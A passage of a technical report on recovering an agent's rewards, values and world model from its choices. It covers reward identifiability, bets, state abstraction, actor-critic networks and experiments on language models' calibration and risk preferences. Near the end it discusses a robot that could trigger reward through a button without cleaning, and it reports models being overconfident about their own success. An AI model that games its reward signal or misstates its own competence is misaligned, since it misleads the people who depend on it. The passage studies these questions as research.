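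All this assumes that the reward is the same at every step. If it can change over time, each step has its own set of free values, and any choice of value functions for the steps before the deadline again fits the behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the choice by assuming that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each constant reward over as many steps as it can explain before starting a new one. They prove that the algorithm finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time.

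They also consider rewards built from a small number of unknown features, and use an approximate method to find them. Rolland and colleagues make a related assumption, that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, and find that the reward is easier to identify when there are fewer features. Such assumptions help only if they are true. If an agent's preferences change at every step, an observer who assumes few changes will still infer a reward with few changes whenever one fits the agent's behaviour.

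### A reward that fails in a new environment

Most of the methods above assume that the reward depends on the state and perhaps the action, but not on the outcome. Without that assumption, the earlier result of Skalse and colleagues applies. If an action's transition probabilities change at all, even the whole Q-function in the old environment does not determine the action's average reward in the new one.

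Suppose a robot trying to open a door succeeds 90% of the time in a simulator, and the true reward is 0 whether it succeeds or fails. A learning algorithm might instead infer a reward of −10 for success and 90 for failure. The average inferred reward in the simulator is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 90 = 0, so every Q-value is correct. In a real building, where the robot succeeds only 80% of the time, the average becomes 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 90 = 10. A robot trained there on the inferred reward would keep trying to open doors because it is rewarded for failing.

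The same proof works for any target. The rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two equations. One sets their average in the old environment to its true value, and the other sets their average in the new environment to any chosen number. Two different probability distributions are always linearly independent, so the equations always have a solution. Since policies, advantages and values can all be computed from the Q-function, they don't contain the missing information either.

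Limiting the size of rewards reduces the damage. If the rewards for the robot's attempts had to lie between −1 and 1, the average in the real building could be at most 0.11. The theorem also depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the Q-function determines it completely.

Observing the robot under a second discount factor in the same simulator can reveal the average reward for trying the door, but not the separate rewards for success and failure. Observing it in buildings with different success rates can reveal the separate rewards, but only if the observer accounts for the average reward changing with the success rate. Cao and colleagues' theorem for two environments assumes that each action's average reward is the same in both, so an observer who applied it to these buildings would find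 either no common reward or the wrong one.

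## Choices between bets: the doubling cube and agents with many goals

The methods of the last section require either a second agent with the same reward or a reward of a known form. Without either, a single agent can still reveal its values if it must choose between continuing and taking a payoff whose value the observer knows. The toll in the two-state world is an example. An agent that accepts a toll of 0.9 to leave A shows that leaving is worth at least that much to it.

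### The doubling cube

Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice to move checkers around a board. Someone who watches only the checker moves of a strong player learns which move is best in each position, but not how likely the player is to win. A move that raises the chance of winning from 10% to 12% looks the same as one that raises it from 80% to 82%.

Decisions about the stakes reveal more. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake, which a special die called the doubling cube records. The opponent can decline and lose the current stake, or accept and play on for twice as much. Let the current stake be 1 and let p be the opponent's chance of winning. Declining is worth −1. Accepting brings 2 with probability p and −2 with probability 1 − p, an average of 2(2p − 1). The opponent should therefore accept when

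2(2p − 1) ≥ −1

which means p ≥ 1/4. If the opponent judges the position correctly, accepting shows a winning chance of at least 25%, and declining shows a chance of at most 25%.

The calculation leaves out two rules. The first is that only the player who accepts a double may make the next one. This right to redouble has value, so accepting can be correct with a chance of winning below 25%. Suppose that the chance of winning changes only in tiny steps, and let q be the lowest chance at which accepting is correct. A player who accepts at q can wait until the chance reaches 1 − q and then double. The opponent then has chance q, at which accepting and declining are equally good, so the redoubler gains the current stake of 2. The chance of reaching 1 − q before falling to 0 is q/(1 − q), so accepting is worth 4q/(1 − q) − 2. Declining is worth −1, and setting the two equal gives q = 1/5. In a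 real game a single roll can change the chances a lot, so the right to redouble is worth less and the threshold lies between 20% and 25%.

The other omitted rule is the gammon, a win that counts double because the loser has not taken any checkers off the board. If a third of the opponent's losses would be gammons, accepting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) × 4/3, and the threshold rises to 5/14, or about 36%. The minimum chance of winning implied by an acceptance therefore depends on what the players stand to win and lose.

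One acceptance gives only one inequality for p, the opponent's chance of winning. If an offer could multiply the stake by any number c, the opponent should accept when p ≥ (1 − 1/c)/2. The threshold is 10% for c = 1.25 and 33% for c = 3, so offers with different values of c would narrow down any p below 50%.

### Cash offers in the two-state world

An observer can do the same in the two-state world by offering the agent a single cash payment m. If the agent accepts, it gets m and the run ends. If it refuses, the offer disappears and the run continues. Refusing is worth V*, so the agent accepts offers above 1 in A and above 2 in B. If the observer knows that no value exceeds 2, each offer can halve the remaining range, so eight offers are enough to find a state's value to within 0.01.

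The agent's responses to the offers distinguish rewards that its ordinary behaviour could not. An agent with V* = (10, 0) also moves from A and stays in B, but it would refuse a payment of 9 in A and accept a payment of 0.1 in B. Adding 1 to every reward leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, but it raises the lowest acceptable payment from 1 to 3 in A and from 2 to 4 in B.

This works only because the observer knows that the payment is worth m to the agent in every state. Suppose instead that potential-based shaping applies to the payment too. The payment ends the run, and the potential at the end is zero, so shaping changes its worth from m to m − Φ(s). Continuing is worth V*(s) − Φ(s). The potential cancels, and the agent accepts the same offers as before. With the potential Φ = (−9, 2) from the section on shaping, the comparison looks like this:

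| State | Rewards | Worth of continuing | Worth of the payment | Agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | original | 1 | m | above 1 |
| A | shaped | 10 | m + 9 | above 1 |
| B | original | 2 | m | above 2 |
| B | shaped | 0 | m − 2 | above 2 |

An observer who sees only the acceptances cannot tell an agent with V* = (1, 2), who values money equally everywhere, from an agent with V* = (10, 0), who values money more in A. The payment plays the same role as the reference choice in economics, whose payoff the economist must assume.

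If the observer knows only that the payment is worth the same in both states, m + k for some unknown k, the offers still show that B is worth 1 more than A, but not what either state is worth.

If the agent is soft-optimal, offering a single payment amount in state s is enough to find V(s), the soft value. The agent accepts a payment m with probability 1/(1 + exp((V(s) − m)/λ)). Under the original rewards with λ = 1, it accepts a payment of 1 in A 31.9% of the time, and an observer can solve for V(A) = 1.76 from this frequency. Offering one known payment in each state therefore reveals the state values, which are exactly what a soft-optimal policy leaves undetermined.

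### Offers that stay open

If an offer remains available, the payment at which an agent accepts it can exceed the value of what the agent gives up. Suppose a box costs 1 to open and contains 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Opening it gains 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average, so an agent should give up the box for any one-off payment m above 1. If the agent can still take the payment after finding the box empty, opening is worth −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8m, which is more than m for every payment below 5. An observer who mistook the open offer for a one-off offer would conclude that the box was worth 5 rather than 1.

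The threshold of 5 is the box's Gittins index, which is used to choose between several projects when one can work on only one at a time. Suppose a project were the only one available and one could retire at any moment with a fixed reward. The project's index is the smallest reward that would make it worth retiring immediately, which *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) calls "the equitable surrender value". *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) applies the index to a choice between a risky option and a sure payoff. The best strategy takes the sure payoff if the index is lower than that payoff and experiments with the risky option if it is higher.

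The index also gives the best order in which to try several projects. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, credits this result to Weitzman for boxes and to Gittins for the general problem. The rule is to take the action with the highest index, counting a prize already found as an option whose index is its amount. Suppose a second box also costs 1 to open but certainly contains 4. Opening it alone gains 3, while opening the risky box alone gains only 1 on average. But the second box's index is 3, which is lower than the risky box's, so the rule is to open the risky box first and the second only if the risky one is empty. This gains an average of −1 + 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, compared with 3.2 for opening the second box first and then the risky one.

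In the two-state world, an open offer and a one-off offer have the same thresholds, since the agent learns nothing by waiting. In A, for instance, waiting one step for the same payment halves its value.

### Recovering the dynamics from either-or goals

Backgammon players' doubling decisions reveal their chances of winning because both sides know the stakes. An agent that follows instructions can face simpler bets, in which every option has the same prize, achieving the goal. Its choice reveals which option is more likely to succeed.

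Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use such choices to recover the transition probabilities, which the rest of this report mostly takes as known. Their agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as input along with the history so far. A goal can require a state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and two sequences can form an either-or goal, which the agent achieves by completing either one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

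To estimate the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, the procedure is:

1. Choose a number of attempts N and some other action b to use as a signal.
2. For a threshold k, give the agent an either-or goal. It can start with action a, then try a in state s N times and reach s′ at most k times. Or it can start with action b, then make the same N attempts and reach s′ more than k times.
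3. Record the agent's first action, which shows which bet it has chosen.
4. Raise k from 0 until the agent first chooses "at most k". Call this threshold k*.
5. Estimate p as (k* − ½)/N, or as 0 if k* is 0.

After each attempt the agent has to get back to s. It can always do this eventually, because Richens and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the probabilities do not change over time. The best strategy for either bet then succeeds with a probability that depends only on p. The number of successes follows the binomial distribution, as if the agent were tossing a biased coin N times.

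Suppose that moving from A to B in the two-state world works only 70% of the time, while moving back always works. The agent starts in B, and its first action is only a signal. With N = 10 attempts, the chances of the two bets are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | at most 7 |
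| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | at most 8 |

An optimal agent switches at k = 7, so the estimate is 0.65. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. The observer needs to see only the agent's first action, not the attempts themselves.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. In the example, an agent with δ = 0.5 may choose a bet that is at least half as likely to win as the other. It can therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

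Their Theorem 1 bounds the error. For any such agent with n greater than 1, the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound follows from how far the switch can be from the average number of successes, NP. The agent's choices at k* and just before it imply that the chance of at least k* successes, and the chance of at most k*, are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). A standard inequality for random variables (Chebyshev's, in its one-sided form) then limits the distance between k* and NP to √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)). Dividing by N gives the error in the estimate. Since N attempts need a goal of depth 2N + 1, replacing N by (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem. For P = 0.7, the bound is:

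| Failure rate δ | 100 attempts (depth 201) | 10,000 attempts (depth 20,001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.014 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent must therefore encode an accurate model, if it keeps up that rate on very long goals. When δ is small and n is large, the model's error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

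Agents need not know about rare events. With 100 attempts, an optimal agent prefers "at most 0 successes" for any P below about 0.7%, so it makes the same choices whether the event is that rare or impossible. The theorem is also only about what information the policy contains, not whether the agent uses that information to plan.

The either-or goals have to involve repeated attempts, which turn the size of a probability into a question about which of two bets is likelier. With a one-step goal, the agent's choice shows only which option is best, as a checker move does. Theorem 2 shows that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the very next step, its policy places no limit on any single transition probability. If such an agent moves from A when asked to be in B next, we learn only that moving is at least as likely as staying to lead to B. The probabilities could be 0.7 and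 0, or 0.2 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove the general case by noting that if all actions in a state have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever those effects are.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random behaviour 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length.

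They used simpler bets than in the proof. In one, the agent chooses between N successes in a row and k failures in a row. With P = 0.7 and N = 10, ten successes have probability 0.028. Two failures have probability 0.09 and three have probability 0.027, so the agent bets on the failures at k = 2 and switches to the successes at k = 3. The observer takes the midpoint, 2.5, and solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5, which gives an estimate of 0.72.

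These are the average errors over all transitions:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Agents with more training gave better estimates. Deeper goals improved the estimates up to a depth of about 50 and very little after that, because by then the bets recovered the agent's beliefs almost exactly and most of the remaining error was in those beliefs. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The estimates were still accurate because the agents did well on average.

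The agents in the experiment planned with an explicit model learned from the data. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model from choices alone. The claim that agents built without an explicit model must also encode one rests on the theorem.

Richens and colleagues add that if an agent is competent by the standard of its own beliefs rather than the facts, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. Strictly speaking, accepting a double in backgammon also shows only what the player believes about the position.

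### From the dynamics to the value of a goal

An observer who has the transition probabilities can calculate a value from a stated goal. If the reward is 1 for achieving the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the value of a state is the highest achievable probability of success from that state. In the example, the best chance of reaching B from A within two attempts is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and the estimate of 0.65 gives 0.88. The agent's own chance may be lower, but its failure rate limits the gap.

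Errors in the per-move estimate grow with the length of the goal. The true chance of ten successful moves in a row is 2.8%, but an estimate of 0.65 per move gives 1.3%. Values for long goals need a more accurate model, which is why the depth of the agent's competence matters.

An observer can estimate the value of a single goal without recovering all the dynamics if the environment contains an action with a known chance of success. Suppose the action works half the time, and the agent would rather bet on achieving the goal than on succeeding at the action twice in a row, but not rather than on succeeding once. Its chance of achieving the goal is then between 25% and 50%.

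Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing side of a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their procedure derives a model from a policy and goals. The observer supplies the goals, so the result does not show how much the agent would value one goal over another if left to itself.

### Agents that randomise, see only part of the state or fail at some goals

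Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption when δ is below one half. The method needs this condition because the two bets' chances of success add up to 1, so an agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time. That is at least half the best possible chance, but the agent's choices contain no information.

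For smaller failure rates, the observer looks for the threshold at which the agent starts to choose "at most k" more than half the time. If δ is 0.2, the agent must choose the better bet more than half the time whenever that bet's chance of winning exceeds 62.5%. With 100 attempts, P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's error bound is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that does not randomise.

The result also holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. Wandering at random eventually leads to every attempt that the bets require, so the agent only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed. It may achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state. If all states look alike and the goals concern only what the agent sees, an agent can be optimal without knowing the dynamics. A penalty for taking longer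 might also break the proof, since random wandering would no longer be optimal.

Cifuentes also shows that simple bets like those in the experiment are enough for a guarantee. If each option is a single sequence, such as N successes in a row, the error shrinks at a rate of log n/n. The bets in the original proof combine a huge number of sequences, because a given number of successes can occur in many orders.

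Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average. The argument relates regret to the probability w of choosing the worse bet. If the better bet has chance ½ + m, then

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where regret is the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible chance. For bets with chances of 0.65 and 0.35, a regret of 0.1 means that the agent chooses the worse bet 22% of the time. For chances of 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always chose the worse bet would have a regret of only 0.04, so low regret says almost nothing about near-even bets. But mistakes on near-even bets occur close to the true switching point, and they have little effect on the estimate.

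Nayebi's estimate adds up the probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all thresholds, subtracts ½ and divides by N. In the example, an optimal agent chooses "more than k" for the seven thresholds from 0 to 6, so the estimate is again 0.65. One version of the error bound is 1.73/√N plus 1.5 times the average regret, plus a term of order 1/N. Unlike in Theorem 1, the regret term does not shrink as goals get longer, because average regret can be low even when the agent fails completely on a few transitions. For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi proves that low regret on bets about future observations requires a memory that separates histories with clearly different prospects.

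In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it is unrealistic to assume an agent is competent at all goals. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a non-optimal deterministic agent that uses only the current state will miss the required standard on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that does 95% as well as possible on one subgoal would do only 0.6% as well as possible on a hundred independent repetitions.

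They therefore test each transition separately, which suits tasks that depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. The agent chooses between betting on exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, and an optimal agent prefers r when P is below (r + 1)/(N + 1). In the example with ten attempts, it switches at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 7.5/11 = 0.68. The error bound for an optimal agent is 1/(2(N + 1)). With a failure rate of δ, the bound has an extra term of about δP(1 − P) that more attempts do not remove. Neighbouring outcomes have similar probabilities, so even a small tolerance for mistakes changes where the agent switches.

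To certify a transition, Lu and colleagues' algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks that it lies within the range implied by the agent's choices. It can therefore audit an agent in a simulator with known dynamics, but it cannot certify what an agent knows about an environment whose dynamics the auditor does not know.

### Language models offered stated payoffs

Researchers can offer language models bets in plain words, ask them for their probabilities, and check whether their choices match. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it failed. Declining cost nothing, so a model maximizing average profit should have accepted whenever its chance of success was at least 50%. They chose the tasks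 so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract brought no profit on average.

All the models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were overconfident and remained so after seeing their own failures. But their decisions were close to rational given the probabilities they stated. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero.

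Sonnet 3.5's stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. If a model weighs a $1 loss twice as heavily as a $1 gain, its threshold for accepting is 67% instead of 50%, so it could decline a bet while stating a 60% chance of success. An observer who ignored risk aversion would wrongly infer that the model put its chance below 50%.

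A choice between a gamble and a sure amount shows risk aversion more directly. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often several models chose the gamble, depending on whether its average payoff was higher than, lower than or equal to the sure amount:

| Model | Higher | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
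| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |

The first four mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, and preferred the sure amount when the averages were equal. GPT-4o-mini took more than half of the unfavourable gambles, so its acceptances are weak evidence of what it expected to gain.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed. A model had to act or hold, for example by deciding whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. If acting needlessly incurs a loss of c₁ and failing to act when needed incurs a loss of c₂, acting is right when the probability of the event is at least c₁/(c₁ + c₂). The doubling cube is a special case. Accepting a double and then losing is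 1 point worse than declining, and declining a game one would have won is 3 points worse than accepting, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The paper used five pairs of losses, with thresholds from 9% to 91%. A coherent model that acts when the threshold is 17% and holds when it is 50% must therefore believe that the probability is between 17% and 50%.

Yamin and colleagues tested six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Before training, the models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and changed those probabilities when given the stakes. The researchers then trained the models on their own original probabilities, paired with the actions those probabilities implied. This made the models' choices much more coherent, including in subject areas and descriptions of the stakes not used in training. In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs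 with irrelevant text, so that no threshold existed, and trained the models to name the missing cost instead of choosing.

Other studies set prices or scores in the same way. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept inconveniences such as hunger or delay, and estimated each price from the point where refusals turned into acceptances. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o accepted only considerably larger ones. Mixtral tended to accept any sum for waiting another hour for a food delivery but no sum for a moderately painful stimulus, so the offers give only an upper limit on its price for the first and a lower limit for the second. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), models could answer a multiple-choice question or refuse. With 1 point for a correct answer, −8 for a wrong one and 0 for refusing, a model should answer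 only if it is at least 89% sure. With 4 points and −1, the threshold is 20%, so even a blind guess among four options is worth making.

These inferences assume that a payoff named in a prompt matters to the model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough to predict 94% of the model's other choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was judged best. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons, so the tasks left room for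 improvement.

The choices between outcomes therefore gave a consistent ranking, but the ranking did not predict effort. Zhou and Ackerman tested promised outcomes rather than cash for accepting a task, so their result does not contradict the contract experiment, where payoffs did affect what the models accepted. But it means an observer cannot use the price at which a model accepts one offer to measure how hard it will work for another.

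## What an agent must store to act optimally

An observer can't recover an agent's values from its best actions alone, but the agent may need only those actions to act optimally. In the two-state world, a table of best actions is enough. If actions are named after the states they lead to, the table reduces to one instruction, "go to B", because that is the best action in both states. An agent that follows this instruction acts optimally without knowing which state it is in, and it stores nothing that distinguishes the state worth 1 from the state worth 2.

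An agent may need values to learn which actions are best, even if it can then discard them and still carry out the policy.

### Which states an agent can treat as one

Treating several states as one is called state abstraction. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman reduced the many known ways of merging states to five. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list them by what the merged states must have in common:

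- the same rewards and transition probabilities
- the same Q-values under every policy
- the same Q*
- the same best action, with the same value
- the same best action

Each rule demands less than the one above it and so allows more merging. Suppose a player can advance or retreat, a win gives a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. These are the chances of winning in four positions:

| Position | Advance | Retreat |
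|---|---|---|
| Winning | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Winning, with one more decision after advancing | 0.9 with best play | 0.5 |
| Winning, but retreat is dangerous | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Losing | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The first two positions have the same Q*, but their Q-values differ under some policies because a careless player could waste the extra decision. The third has the same best move and optimal value as the first, but a different Q* for retreating. The losing position has only its best move in common with the others. An agent that merges all four and stores only "advance" still plays each of them optimally.

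Walsh and colleagues show how much merging can reduce the number of states in a grid world whose states have four variables: the X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. Changing the colour or the counter reduces the agent's reward and brings no benefit. Merging states with the same Q* values removes the counter but keeps the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. Merging states with the same best action and the same value for that action keeps only X and Y. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, each square has 10,000 states, which the first merge reduces to 100 and the second to 1. Merging states with the same best action, whatever its value, keeps only X.

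### Why Q-learning can miss a simple policy

Now suppose the game opens with a choice between a careful move, which leads to the winning position, and a greedy move, which captures a piece for an immediate reward of 0.1 but leads to the losing position. The careful move is worth 0.9 and the greedy move is worth 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the optimal policy is to open carefully and then advance.

An agent that has merged the winning and losing positions can carry out this policy, but Q-learning will not learn it. Q-learning estimates the value of an opening move as its reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and both moves lead to the merged state. If the agent has tried both openings equally often, it estimates the merged state at 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. The estimates are then 0.5 for the careful move and 0.6 for the greedy one. As the agent plays the greedy move more often,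 the average falls towards 0.1, but the greedy move's estimate always stays 0.1 higher.

*Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation* shows more generally that if the average rewards and transition probabilities of the merged states converge, Q-learning converges to the solution of a problem with those averages. In the example, the averaged problem has a different optimal policy from the original problem.

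Policy search avoids this problem because it compares the returns of whole policies and never requires a value for the merged state. Opening carefully and then advancing yields 0.9 on average, while opening greedily and then advancing yields 0.2. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work when Q-learning fails.

The other four rules are safe for planning, because an optimal policy for the merged problem is also optimal in the original one. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the first three. Under the fourth, which merges states that share a best action and its value, Q-learning's value estimates may never converge if the agent keeps changing its behaviour, but its greedy policy is still optimal.

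Jong and Stone call a state feature policy-irrelevant if states that differ only in that feature share an optimal action. Checking this requires a learned policy but no model of the environment, so the method suits an agent that has already solved some problems and must decide which features to ignore in others. However, the example shows that a Q-learner that starts again with only the remaining features may fail.

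### What policy networks and value networks extract

Neural networks can merge observations on their own by mapping many different ones to similar features in their inner layers. Many algorithms train an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates values used to judge those actions. The two often share most of their layers.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that sharing a representation between the actor and critic harms the actor because the critic needs extra information. Their example is Ninja, a game in the Procgen benchmark with randomly generated levels. Two levels start with the same situation but different backgrounds, and the best action in both is to move right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, so with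 a discount factor of 0.99 the two starting states would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1.

The opening does not reveal how long the level is, so a critic can predict both values only by memorising something like the background. An actor that shares the critic's layers may also learn to depend on the background, and then fail on new levels. Consistent with this, PPO agents trained on more levels scored better on new ones but predicted values less accurately.

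Earlier researchers had found that simply separating the networks made learning much worse, because the actor's own training signal is sparse and noisy. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained a separate actor to predict advantages as well, since these depend less than values on how much of the level remains. They also penalised features that revealed which of two observations came first. With PPO's score set to 100, their agent scored 132 on the training levels and 164 on new ones. The best rival, phasic policy gradient (PPG), which periodically trains the actor's network to predict values, scored 145 and 152. In a smaller test, actors trained to predict values instead of advantages did worse on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps.

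*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe, et al., 2025) gives an example in which the ideal actor and the ideal critic need entirely different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a defective part ends the run. The agent needs to know only whether the current part is defective to act well, and only how many parts remain to predict its return. An agent that knew only the number of remaining parts could do no better than reject everything.

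They then measured what real networks extract. They trained PPO, PPG and a variant of PPG on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with shared and with separate networks. Afterwards they estimated the mutual information between the networks' features and several other quantities, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The table shows how PPO's separate networks differ from its shared network:

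| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
| which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features lost most of their information about which observations follow each other, as in the assembly-line example. But they gained information about the return, although this actor was not trained to predict it. Garcin and colleagues attribute the gain to the observations the agent collects. The critic's estimates still influence the actor's training, which leads the agent to situations where the observations contain more information about the return.

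The separate actor captured about 90% of the information about the return that its observations contained, close to the shared network (89%) and the separate critic (94%). It captured 52% of the information about the level's identity, compared with 65% for the shared network and 88% for the separate critic. An optimal actor does not need value information, but a trained one may keep most of what its observations contain, since ordinary training does not require a network to discard unnecessary information.

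*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses this difference by training one actor in several environments and telling only the critic which environment it is in. The critic can then learn a different value for the same observation in each environment. Only the actor is deployed, so the agent acts without this label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that when the actor and critic share layers, the features may suit predicting values better than choosing actions if the critic dominates training. If the actor dominates, inaccurate values may destabilise learning.

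### Does an agent that maximises reward represent it?

People often infer from an agent's reward-maximising behaviour that it represents reward, or even wants it. The best argument for this inference is that using a single criterion may be the simplest way to act well in many situations.

Suppose the agent in the two-state world sees a toll for moving from A to B and a reward for staying in B, each of which can take 1,000 values. A table of best actions for state A would need a million entries. The rule from the earlier toll example, which is to move if the toll is lower than the reward, covers them all. An agent with limited memory that does well across all these cases probably uses something like this rule, which compares rewards directly. Varying the dynamics as well would make a table even less practical and favour an agent that stores a criterion and works out its actions from it.

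Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against the inference by looking at what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the reward determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the preceding actions, and is not an input to the network. If a robot receives a reward for picking up litter, training strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise litter, approach it and put it away. The trained robot can run these computations without representing the reward signal. Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the signal primarily for its own sake.

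In a fixed environment, the fact that many rewards fit one policy supports this conclusion. Training on the original rewards, with V* = (1, 2), can produce the same table as training on the rewards with V* = (10, 0), and in both cases the agent moves from A and stays in B. Since the agent can be the same in both cases, it cannot represent which rewards trained it. "Maximises reward" is a true description of the table for infinitely many rewards, but it does not describe what the table contains.

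Turner's argument is about agents that learn without a model of their environment. A program that searches possible futures and scores each one with an explicit reward function does optimise that reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments. Part of the disagreement is over whether "target" means the target of the learning algorithm or of the policies it selects, since an algorithm can select policies for their reward even if none of them refers to reward.

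The argument from simplicity is therefore strong only for agents that handle many different payoffs. Even then, the simplest criterion might concern litter instead of the reward signal. As long as every piece of litter put away brings a reward, the two criteria lead to the same actions. They would lead to different actions if, for example, the robot found a button that triggered the reward without cleaning. An agent's success during training does not show which criterion it has learned, or whether it has a single criterion.

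### Containing, computing and using

An agent can "have" a value function in three senses, and each needs its own evidence:

- The policy contains the information if someone could calculate the values from the agent's choices.
- The network computes the values if some quantity inside it tracks them while it runs.
- The network uses the values to choose if changing that quantity changes its choices as a change in value should.

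A table of a soft-optimal agent's action probabilities contains its advantages but computes nothing. Similarly, the log-ratios of a language model trained with a penalty show only what information its probabilities contain, not whether the model computes or uses it. A critic that stays attached to a deployed actor would compute values that the actor doesn't use. DQN contains Q-values, computes them, and uses them by taking the action with the highest one.

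The result that transition probabilities can be recovered from a policy for either-or goals is also about what information the policy contains. Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a model of the environment, but an agent that had memorised an answer to every either-or goal would satisfy their theorem without ever computing a probability.

Nayebi's result about memory goes further because it concerns what the agent must store. But Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. In the game above, an agent whose memory merged the winning and losing positions would still choose the best move every time, but it would fail if offered a bet on the result.

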